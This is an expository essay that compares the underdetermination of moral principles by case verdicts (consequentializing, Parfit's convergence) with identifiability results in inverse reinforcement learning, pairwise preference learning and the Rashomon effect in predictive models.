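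- **Agent neutrality.** R_i(A) = R_j(A), so everyone facing the same options may choose the same ones.
- **No moral dilemmas.** R_i(A) is never empty, so there is always something permissible to do.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

Consequentialism rules out dilemmas in which every option is wrong, because a complete and transitive ranking of any finite set of options puts at least one at the top, and that option is permissible. A theory that bans all violations of rights, but accepts that someone may be unable to avoid violating one, has such dilemmas. Dreier responds that no such theory is plausible, which protects his thesis by limiting it to theories without these dilemmas.

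Satisficing utilitarianism fails dominance. In Brown's example, it permits any option that produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. Suppose three options produce 100, 80 and 120 units. The threshold is 96, so the option with 100 is right and the option with 80 is wrong. Now replace the 120 with 60. The threshold drops to 80, so the options with 100 and 80 are both right. No single ranking can explain both cases, because it would have to place the option with 100 above the option with 80 in the first and level with it in the second.

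The means rule fails agent neutrality, and Brown considers whether ranking outcomes relative to each agent could solve this problem. He objects that if one such ranking fits a theory, many do, because how my outcomes compare with yours never affects what either of us should choose. There is then no single thing, "the good", that everyone should maximize. This is a reason not to call the means rule's counterpart consequentialist, but the two still give the same verdicts. That matters most for anyone extracting principles, because no case will separate the two.

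The limits of the recipe therefore depend on which rankings one allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts self/other utilitarianism as a form of consequentialism. On that theory, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better both overall and for everyone other than the agent, so the theory uses two rankings. Brown's definition allows only one, and he shows that a close version of the theory violates dominance. In a later paper, Hurley argues that even Aristotelian virtue ethics and Kantian ethics resist being recast as consequentialist. One danger he identifies is that the ranking omits features those theories treat as relevant, so its verdicts no longer match theirs.

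A more permissive approach redescribes the options. In an example from Amartya Sen that Dietrich and List discuss, a polite guest may take any piece of cake except the biggest. From a big, a medium and a small piece, the guest may take the medium one, but if the big piece is gone, only the small one is allowed. No ranking of the three pieces yields both verdicts. A ranking becomes possible if we describe the options as "a medium piece when a bigger one is available" and "a medium piece when none is". But Dietrich and List point out that if every option can occur in only one choice, any set of verdicts will fit some ranking, which will merely list them.

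### Equivalence can end where uncertainty begins

All of these results concern acts whose outcomes are settled. Brown explicitly sets aside what agents should do when they are unsure what will happen. Some philosophers consequentialize to deal with that question. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does so to apply decision theory to a deontological theory when information is imperfect.

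Decision theory usually requires numbers as well as an order. Suppose a theory ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit that order, and so do scores of 10, 1 and 0. Both sets give the same verdict on every choice between known outcomes. But suppose an agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The gamble has an expected score of 5 on either scale, so an agent who maximizes expected score will take the middle outcome if it scores 9 and gamble if it scores 1.

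Two principle sets that agree whenever outcomes are known may therefore still disagree about a risky case, in which case their tie is only transient. People reach all the footbridge verdicts, for instance, on the assumption that the man's body will certainly stop the trolley. If pushing him had only a one-in-two chance of success, a person's verdict might separate principles that agreed on every case philosophers had described.

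### The reverse recipe

If consequentialists can copy the verdicts of deontologists, deontologists can also copy those of consequentialists, which Hurley calls *deontologizing*. A consequentialist theory ranks outcomes and derives the rightness of acts from that ranking. Hurley proposes ranking the acts themselves. Whatever made an outcome better now counts as a reason that makes the act better, and people ought to do the best act, meaning the one that good reasons decisively support. The order stays the same, so the verdicts do too, but the value of outcomes no longer has to explain them.

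Benjamin Sachs suggested the cruder method of writing down a "do" or "don't" for every verdict the consequentialist theory gives. Shelly Kagan had dismissed a similar list as a shopping list. Such a list, like a list of past verdicts, offers no general principle. *Going Algorithmic* tries to improve on it with tools from the deontological tradition, such as W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, which are real duties that other duties can outweigh. If the consequentialist theory requires a lie in one case and forbids it in another, the deontologist can say that the duty not to lie is outweighed in the first case and prevails in the second.

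The deontologist must then add a claim about what makes acts right. Portmore, for example, "Kantianizes" utilitarianism. A Kantian says that an act is permissible if and only if it treats humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. Someone who wants the utilitarian's verdicts can add that we treat humanity as an end exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximizing total utility. This Kantian would push the man off the footbridge and explain that doing so respects all six people equally.

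The method works only if a principle is vague enough to be adapted to match a rival's verdicts. *Going Algorithmic* gives the counterexample of a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, where the theory specifies who those people are. No one could make its verdicts match those of utilitarianism, which will sometimes require one of the chosen to suffer for the greater benefit of others. It is also unclear whether a deontologized theory would be systematic enough for anyone to want it.

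Still, the reverse recipe weakens the argument from consequentializing to consequentialism. Hurley concludes that consequentializing by itself gives no support to consequentialism, and that any support must come from other premises. The usual one is the appealing idea that it is always permissible to do what is best. But a deontologist who ranks acts can accept that idea too, taking "what is best" to mean the best act, and can deny that the best act always has the best outcome.

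### Verdicts and the reasons behind them

Dietrich and List give a way to state exactly what equivalent theories share and how they differ. They call each choice situation a context, K, and write [K] for the options available in it. A theory's verdicts form a *rightness function*, R, which picks out the permissible options, R(K), in every context. The verdicts follow from a *reasons structure*, which specifies which properties matter in each context and includes a weighing relation that specifies which sets of properties weigh at least as much as which others.

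Write N(x,K) for the properties of option x that matter in context K, and ⊵ for "at least matches". The reasons structure then yields the verdicts by the formula

R(K) = {x in [K] : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for every y in [K]}.

Under the formula, an option is permissible when its relevant properties at least match those of every alternative. The formula derives verdicts from reasons, and more than one reasons structure can lead to the same R.

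Their example is ethical egoism, the view that each person should do what is best for themselves. Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose between the same two options. The first gives Ann 5 units of welfare and Ben 1, and the second gives Ann 2 and Ben 4.

| | Named-person structure | Own-welfare structure |
|---|---|---|
| What matters when Ann chooses | Ann's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| What matters when Ben chooses | Ben's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
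| How it matters | More outweighs less | More outweighs less |
| What Ann should choose | 5 for Ann, 1 for Ben | 5 for Ann, 1 for Ben |
| What Ben should choose | 2 for Ann, 4 for Ben | 2 for Ann, 4 for Ben |

The verdicts will match for any numbers and any number of people. But different things matter for different people on the named-person structure, while the same thing matters for everyone on the own-welfare structure. Only the named-person structure is consequentialist in Dietrich and List's sense, which requires that only properties of the options themselves matter. "Ann's welfare is 5" is true of an option whoever chooses it, but "the chooser's welfare is 5" is true of that option only when Ann is the chooser.

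This framework shows that verdicts can never distinguish *universalism*, on which the same properties matter in every context, from *relativism*, on which different properties matter in different contexts. Dietrich and List prove that if any reasons structure produces a set of verdicts, some universalist structure produces the same set. So if an extractor reports that a person applies different standards in different cultures, the person's verdicts alone can't show that the report is right, because a single standard that mentions culture, such as "respect the local customs", could produce the same verdicts.

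Verdicts can, however, rule out theories on which only the options' own properties matter. The polite guest's verdicts do so, because whether a piece of cake is the biggest depends on what else is on the plate. Verdicts can sometimes also show that more than one property matters. But these conclusions hold only if we restrict which properties a theory may use. Someone who allows "being this option in this context" as a property can explain any verdicts with a single kind of reason. What the evidence can establish therefore depends on a vocabulary chosen beforehand, as it did with "grue" and "meffect" in the previous section.

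### One theory or two

Philosophers disagree about what it means that theories from opposed schools can give the same verdicts. Louise concluded that "we are now all under the consequentialist umbrella". Brown objects by imagining that he hires someone to paint his red house blue, and the painter instead builds a blue copy next to it, leaving the original red. Likewise, building a consequentialist copy of the means rule does not make the rule itself consequentialist. A consequentializer could reply by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize, so that anyone who accepts the means rule is already maximizing the good in that sense. But by similar reasoning, the reverse recipe would make everyone a Kantian and a contractualist too, and Portmore finds it absurd that one person could hold all these rival views at once.

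Brown worries about the opposite result. If some form of consequentialism matched every possible theory, telling us to maximize the good would say no more than telling us to do what is right. He thinks the theories that the recipe fails to match are good news for consequentialists, because they show that consequentialism excludes something. *Going Algorithmic* gives a different answer, which would hold even if the recipe worked for every theory. Consequentialists also make a claim about *why* acts are right, and that claim excludes a great deal, whatever the verdicts are.

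Dreier holds that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and he accepts neither conclusion. He thinks that to call an outcome good is to say little more than that we should choose it, so a consequentialist who calls an outcome bad because it contains a lie adds nothing to the claim that lying is wrong. His position also requires the thesis that only a moral view's verdicts matter. He concedes that most people find this thesis even less plausible than the claim that every plausible theory has a consequentialist equivalent.

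In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. A. Schroeder gives an example of what the notational reading leaves out. Frances Kamm holds that killing one person to save others is wrong because people are inviolable. Inviolability is a status that people have whatever anyone does to them, so no act can produce more or less of it. Her consequentialist counterpart has to say that outcomes in which someone is violated are bad. They reach the same verdicts, but valuing a person's status is different from wanting fewer violations.

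Baumann reads equivalent theories as real rivals that differ in explanation. He argues that "because" has a direction that agreement in verdicts lacks. Even if an act treats people as ends exactly when it has the highest-ranked outcome, that does not settle which of these facts makes the act right. Dreier can reply that the explanations are also notational variants, and Baumann admits that he has not refuted this.

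The notational reading is more convincing for some pairs than for others. The two-level counterpart of the means rule uses "outcome" and "better" in such unusual senses that it is hard to identify anything its supporters believe and supporters of the means rule deny. But a utilitarian and a Kantianized utilitarian both use their central terms in familiar ways. One says that pushing the man is right because it produces more happiness, and the other says it is right because it respects everyone as an end. These look like different beliefs, even though both people would push the man.

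### Whether the counterparts are gimmicks

Robert Nozick called a similar manoeuvre gimmicky in 1974, and many philosophers have shared his suspicion. Philosophers of science raise the same complaint about André Kukla's recipe for constructing rivals to any scientific theory. The recipe turns a theory T into a rival on which T holds whenever somebody is observing, but the universe follows different laws at all other times. No scientist would take this rival seriously, even though no observation could separate it from T.

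*The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* argues that the moral recipes are more respectable than Kukla's. Philosophers such as Sen and John Broome had used broad outcomes and relative goodness before anyone spoke of consequentializing. Some consequentializers also believe the theories they construct, whereas Kukla admits that his are bizarre. This shows that the counterparts are not absurd, but not that they explain anything.

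Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin make the more precise objection that manufactured scientific theories are parasitic, because they depend entirely on the theory they copy. Hurley argues similarly about ethics that if we rank acts by their permissibility and then rank the outcomes to match, the ranking of outcomes is "an explanatory fifth wheel". The two-level ranking has this fault, because nobody could tell which level an outcome belongs to without first applying the means rule.

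Portmore answers that we could have reached the same ranking by another route. We have opinions about which outcomes an agent should prefer as well as about which acts are right, and we can bring the two into reflective equilibrium. Someone might judge, without consulting any rule about killing, that a decent person would rather fail to prevent five murders than commit one. If enough judgments of that sort supported the ranking, it would have evidence of its own. The objection therefore succeeds only against a counterpart whose ranking lacks such independent support. An extractor that merely rewrites "never use a death as a means" as "prefer outcomes in which you have not used a death as a means" has not found a second explanation with evidence behind it.

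### Convergence without a recipe

Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011) contains the best-known argument that major moral theories agree without one having been copied from another. Parfit rejected consequentializing because it doesn't use "good" in any ordinary sense. Instead, he developed what he considered the best versions of three theories and argued that they support the same principles. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) sets out his argument.

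1. On Parfit's Kantian theory, an act is wrong unless it accords with principles that everyone could rationally will everybody to accept.
2. Everyone has strong reasons to want what is best from an impartial point of view, and no other reasons decisively outweigh these.
3. Everyone could therefore rationally will the principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argues that these are the only principles everyone could rationally will.
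4. Those are also the principles of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them.
5. The same principles are very probably the ones that nobody could reasonably reject, which is the test used by contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon.

Parfit concluded that the three schools had been "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Critics have attacked the second step in particular. If a parent has decisive reason to reject a principle that would let her child die to save two strangers, not everyone could rationally will the impartially best principles. The Kantian and the rule consequentialist might then disagree about what she should do. Members of all three schools have also complained that Parfit misrepresented their view, and that the theories agree only because he had revised them in favour of a rival school.

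Even if the argument succeeds, the schools still disagree about why acts are right. A consequentialist will say that keeping a promise is right because accepting a rule that requires it has good results, a Kantian because everyone could will that rule, and a contractualist because nobody could reasonably object to it. Baumann thinks that Parfit overlooked this disagreement, and bases a sceptical argument about moral truth on it.

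Parfit's case can't be dismissed as a gimmick, because he argued for each theory at length on its own merits. But this also limits his conclusion, which depends on the exact versions he chose, whereas a recipe applies to any theory that meets its conditions. Those versions do not include act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own outcome. Parfit later tried to bring it closer to the others but only partly reconciled them, so some cases still separate it from the rest.

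## What choices can reveal about goals: results from inverse reinforcement learning

Philosophers have found rival moral principles that no case judgments could ever tell apart, but they have constructed these rivals one at a time, which does not show how many there are. Computer scientists and economists study the related problem of inferring what somebody wants from what they do. Under stated assumptions, they have proved exactly which goals remain consistent with somebody's behavior after unlimited observation.

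In their model, an agent moves through *states*, such as places in a building. In each state it takes an action, and the *environment* determines how likely each next state is. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by g^t, where the *discount factor*, g, is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state, or how often it takes each action there. The best policies have the highest expected total of discounted reward. While reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy, *inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function behind a given policy.

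Copying an agent's policy is enough to reproduce its behaviour in familiar surroundings. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that we need the reward to predict what agents will do when their surroundings change. A policy is roughly analogous to a list of verdicts, and a reward function to moral principles, because principles have the same advantage over verdicts.

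### The reward of zero

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They identified degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Every policy is then equally good, so this reward is consistent with any behaviour.

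Ng and Russell responded with rules of thumb that are sensible but don't come from the behaviour. They preferred the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and they penalized reward functions that are non-zero in many states.

Moral verdicts are more informative than behaviour in this respect. A person who calls even one act wrong has ruled out the principle that everything is permissible. Behaviour shows only what the agent did, not whether the agent thought the alternatives were wrong.

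### Potential shaping

Other rivals are harder to dismiss. Take any function F that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + g F(s′) − F(s),

where action a leads from state s to state s′. This change is called *potential shaping*, and it never alters which policies are best.

Suppose a nurse on a ward can treat a patient immediately with what is at hand, or first go to the pharmacy for a better drug. There are three states: on the ward, at the pharmacy, and patient treated. Let g be 0.5, and let F be 2 on the ward, 10 at the pharmacy, and 0 once the patient is treated.

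| Step | R | g F(s′) − F(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | 3 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 1 |
| Fetch the drug | 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Treat with the drug | 8 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −2 |

Under R, treating at once is worth 3 and fetching the drug first is worth 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4. Under R′, the same options are worth 1 and 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. Fetching the drug first is better by 1 under both, but R rewards the nurse for treating the patient, while R′ rewards the trip to the pharmacy and penalizes the treatment that follows.

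The same thing happens in general because the added terms cancel. The first step adds g F(s₁) − F(s₀). The second adds g² F(s₂) − g F(s₁), which cancels the first step's g F(s₁), and so on. After n steps, only gⁿ F(sₙ) − F(s₀) is left. The first term approaches zero as n grows, or is zero once the agent reaches a final state where F is 0. Every plan that starts in s₀ therefore loses the same amount, F(s₀), so the order of the plans stays the same.

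Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number are the only changes to a reward function that are guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change can, in some environment, make a worse policy optimal under the new reward. Watching agents that act optimally and share one discount factor therefore can never distinguish R from R′.

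### What more observation can settle

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Many of the theorems therefore assume an agent that makes mistakes in a regular way, taking better actions more often. For such an agent, Cao and colleagues show that every reward function consistent with a policy π has the form

R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − g E[V(s′)],

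where λ measures how noisy the choices are, E is the average over possible next states, and V is *any* function of states. Each choice of V gives a different reward function that fits perfectly. We can check the size of this freedom by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The observed frequencies in each state must sum to one, so they supply only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all, and 10 remain free.

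According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the economists Magnac and Thesmar had already proved in 2002 that potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity left in their equivalent model. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions.

The freedom exists because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward function can separate the two, if the agents' discount factors or environments differ enough. This determines the reward up to an added constant, which does not affect choices. Suppose a more patient nurse has a discount factor of 0.9. For her, fetching the drug first is better by 4.2 under R, but by only 0.2 under the numbers in the R′ column. With λ = 1, she would fetch the drug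 first about 99% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second. The impatient nurse would do so 73% of the time in both.

This comparison rules out R′ but not every alternative. Neither nurse ever returns to the ward, so adding the same amount to both options there would change no choices at either discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for when varying the discount factor is enough, and a negative result for environments containing something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather.

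The theorem about different environments also depends on what rewards can refer to. Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, Ng and colleagues showed that potential shaping leaves optimal behavior unchanged in every environment, so observing more environments cannot rule it out. As with "grue", the vocabulary chosen beforehand determines which hypotheses the evidence can distinguish.

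Another assumption is that the observer knows how much each agent discounts the future. In a toy problem with two agents, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every guess at the two discount factors, some reward function reproduced both agents' behaviour. About 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. The problem is worse for agents who don't discount at a constant rate, like someone who cares a great deal whether a pleasure comes today or tomorrow but not whether it comes in 100 days or 101. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that for any reward function such an agent might have, another would produce the same behaviour but make a different policy best for someone who discounts at a constant rate.

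These results are encouraging when an observer can arrange the environment. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a psychologist who studies a mouse's motives and can rebuild the maze. Choosing the most informative maze, or the most informative moral case, is a separate problem.

### Which differences matter

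A partly unknown reward function may still be good enough for a given use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the data as one function of the true reward, f, and the intended use, such as computing the best policy, as another, h. The data are sufficient for that use if any two reward functions that the data can't separate lead to the same result, that is, if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies h(R₁) = h(R₂).

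They then work out what each type of data leaves undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. A "course of events" in the table is a sequence of states and actions.

| What the observer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every best action in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
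| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with the same F in every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
| Error-free comparisons of partial courses of events | At least multiplication by a positive number and the rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments more |

In an unchanged environment, the first three types of data are always enough to find a best policy, but the error-free comparisons sometimes are not. Like the ranked outcomes in the previous section, they reveal only an order, which does not settle risky choices. Noisy comparisons reveal more because the assumed noise depends on the stakes. If somebody prefers one option to another 99% of the time, the gap in value between them is larger than if they prefer it 60% of the time.

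For moral verdicts, this means that a person's hesitations could show how strongly a consideration weighs with them, which a single firm verdict of "wrong" could not. But the inference works only if the errors follow the assumed formula and the same person judges the same case many times without remembering their last answer. Frequencies across many people cannot replace these repeated judgments, because everyone in a 60% majority may be certain.

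### When the wire is cut

Data that are sufficient in one environment can be useless in another. Suppose a worker is trapped behind a door that opens when somebody presses a button, and the effort of pressing it has a reward of −0.1. One reward function gives 1 for pressing the button, and another gives 1 when the worker is rescued.

| | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Wire intact, reward for pressing | 0.9 | 0 |
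| Wire intact, reward for rescue | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wire cut, reward for pressing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wire cut, reward for rescue | −0.1 | 0 |

While the wire is intact, pressing always leads to rescue, so the two reward functions produce the same behaviour, including the same frequency of mistakes. After somebody cuts the wire, an agent that wants to press the button keeps pressing it, while one that wants the rescue stops and will use a ladder to climb in if one arrives.

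Skalse and colleagues prove that observations of behaviour in the old environment do not constrain the expected rewards of actions whose consequences differ in the new one. For any expected rewards assigned to those actions, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives exactly those values in the new environment. The proof requires that rewards be allowed to depend on what an action leads to, as the reward for rescue does. It applies to any data that can be calculated from the long-run values of actions, including both optimal and noisy behaviour.

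The five trolley verdicts have the same weakness. In all five cases, using a death as a means and killing by bodily contact occur together or not at all, just as pressing and rescue do while the wire is intact. The trapdoor case separates these two features, as cutting the wire separates pressing from rescue.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that observing behavior in sufficiently varied environments guarantees correct predictions in new ones, even when the reward is not fully identified. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue that without such variety we need a further criterion for choosing a policy, because the reward functions that fit the observed behavior may lead to different ones.

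### What pairwise comparisons recover

Developers of language models usually learn rewards from comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people prefer A 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The data therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, which is harmless as long as it is the same for every item.

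It need not be the same when some items are never compared. Suppose a person compares a white lie with a lie in court, and a missed lunch with a broken marriage vow, but never a lie with a broken promise. We can add 50 to both promise scores, or subtract 50, and the model fits exactly as well. It then predicts with near certainty that breaking any promise is better than telling any lie, or that it is worse. *ResponseRank* (2025) states the classical condition, which is that the comparisons must link all the items. (Strictly, a chain of wins must lead from each item to every other, so some upsets are necessary.)

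A reward model that scores text will still score a lie and a broken promise, because it relies on shared features of the wording. But those scores depend more on the model's inductive bias than on anyone's preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes inferring a score from comparisons as underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn the condition about links into a measure they call "connectivity". It is low when two scoring rules can nearly agree on the training comparisons but differ widely on the cases where the model will be used. The researchers trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on the same general-purpose questions.

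| Training data | Average gap between scores | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The first two datasets concentrate on safety, and their comparisons have little connection to the test questions. SHP beat both, even though it has the smallest gaps between scores, which should make it harder to learn from. UltraFeedback, which supplied the test questions, did best. Four datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF despite its lower connectivity. Still, the results suggest that someone who plans to extract principles for medical cases from verdicts about business should first check how the two are connected.

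Pukdee and colleagues also examine preferences that no set of scores could produce. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting model gives A, B and C the same score and so predicts indifference in every pair. More data does not correct this. In an experiment with artificial preferences, the average error in the predicted probabilities after 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model was correct and 6.6 when it was not.

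### When the chooser may be mistaken

All the results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent's goals lead to its choices, including the type of mistakes it makes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer sees the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

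Any reward function then fits any behaviour, since we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces the observed policy. Watching the agent in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner can also account for what the agent does there.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out such explanations, however contrived they seem, by preferring simpler ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

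1. Any planner and reward that fit will generate the policy when combined, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs add almost nothing to a description of the policy. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that ignores rewards. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.
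3. A sensible pair has to contain more. It must specify, for example, how far irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay, and why the distortion seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
4. A simplicity preference will therefore favour the absurd pairs.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so does an agent with the negative of that reward and a planner that works against it, and describing that agent takes only two extra minus signs.

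Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second step and the point about reversed goals for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The third step is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. Even if the conjecture is false, the point about reversed goals shows that simplicity alone can't identify someone's goals.

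They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone cannot supply these assumptions. People often agree about each other's irrationality, so they must already share some of them. Even a modest assumption can be useful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) narrows the choice between reward functions by assuming that the imperfect people being observed do substantially better than some baseline policy. This counts against the reversed goal, because under that goal they would be doing worse than the baseline.

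Moral verdicts pose the same problem, because a verdict that doesn't fit the pattern may be a mistake or may reflect an exception in the person's principle. Suppose a person has condemned nineteen lies and then permits a twentieth, told to comfort a dying patient. Either her principle has an exception for the dying, or sympathy led her to misapply a principle that has none. The trolley verdicts are also consistent with several combinations of principle and error.

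| Principle | Account of the judge's errors | Verdict on pushing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Means rule | None | Correct |
| Save the greater number | Revulsion at close-range killing overrides the principle | Mistaken |
| Forbid what the means rule permits, and permit what it forbids | The judge always gives the opposite verdict | Mistaken |

Each combination yields all five verdicts. Nobody believes the third, but the second is close to Singer's view, and counting matching verdicts can't decide between it and the means rule. Reflective equilibrium depends on normative assumptions for the same reason. Rawls gave more weight to judgments made calmly and without a personal stake because he assumed that strong emotion and self-interest tend to cause mistakes. This is plausible, but anyone who discards hasty or emotional verdicts before extracting principles should state the assumption, since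 someone who thinks emotion reveals moral truth will discard different verdicts.

### Where the comparison with ethics fails

Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning can usually ignore differences that never affect conduct. The nurse's two reward functions, for example, are interchangeable for predicting what she will do on this ward. But they differ as moral principles. "What matters is treating patients" and "What matters is going to the pharmacy, and treating patients is regrettable" lead to the same acts, but only the first could explain why she ought to fetch the drug.

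Skalse and colleagues' test can express this difference. A principle can be used to explain why an act is right as well as to choose the act, and the explanation requires resolving some ambiguity that does not affect the choice. Some scientists also need the right explanation. For example, one of Ng and Russell's aims was to discover which reward a natural system, such as an animal, is really optimizing.

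A second difference is that judging an act is distinct from choosing it. People who condemn lying still lie, so their behaviour may reveal their temptations better than their principles. People can also judge cases that nobody could stage, such as pushing a man to save a thousand, whereas an observer of behaviour would have to wait for such a case to occur.

People can also give reasons for their judgments. Skalse and colleagues prove that two types of data together leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each resolves some ambiguity that the other does not. Stated reasons seem to meet that condition, because someone who says "I condemned it because he was used" has distinguished the means rule from the contact rule without judging a new case. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions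 changes how people assess their own values. An extractor that relies on stated reasons therefore also needs an account of the errors in those reasons.

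## Collecting the models that fit equally well

Theorems about inverse reinforcement learning describe all the goals consistent with some behaviour, but only for agents of an assumed type. Researchers who build predictive models take the more practical approach of collecting the models that fit the data about equally well and seeing where they disagree.

Many different models of the same kind often have about the same minimum error rate. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts in court but tell very different stories about what happened. His simplest example is an equation that predicts an outcome from five variables chosen out of thirty. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman wrote out three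 equations as an illustration. They use 14 different variables, and only one variable appears in more than one equation, so each equation gives a different account of which variables matter.

Breiman saw the same thing in decision trees and neural networks. Removing a random 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from random starting points, he found 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate.

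The *Rashomon set* contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best one. With a margin of zero, it contains only the models that fit best. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) recommends a margin above zero, because a model that fits the training data slightly worse may do better on new cases.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

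Marx and colleagues introduced two measures of how far individual predictions depend on which of these models one uses. Both compare a baseline model, h₀, with its rivals. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one rival contradicts the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share on which any single rival contradicts it. For a Rashomon set S and cases x₁ to xₙ,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_{h in S} 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)}

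discrepancy = max_{h in S} (1/n) Σᵢ 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree.

Suppose the baseline is the means rule, the rivals are the contact and weighing rules, and the cases are the trapdoor and pushing a man to save a thousand. The contact rule contradicts the baseline about the trapdoor, and the weighing rule contradicts it about the push, so ambiguity is 100%. Each rival contradicts the baseline about only one of the two cases, so discrepancy is 50%.

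Both measures are zero on the five judged cases because all three rules give the same verdicts. Marx and colleagues calculate the measures on training data, where their models make many mistakes and can get different cases wrong. For principles that reproduce every verdict, the measures are informative only on unjudged cases.

The result also depends on which rivals one has found. The rule that has no ban but counts a death by bodily contact as ten deaths permits both new acts, and adding it raises discrepancy to 100%.

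Marx and colleagues applied the measures to eight datasets from the American criminal justice system, most of which recorded whether people were arrested again. They considered only linear models, which add up points for features such as age and prior offences and predict rearrest if the total is high enough. To calculate ambiguity, they found the most accurate model that reversed the baseline's prediction for each person. If this model's error was within the margin, the person's prediction depended on the choice of model.

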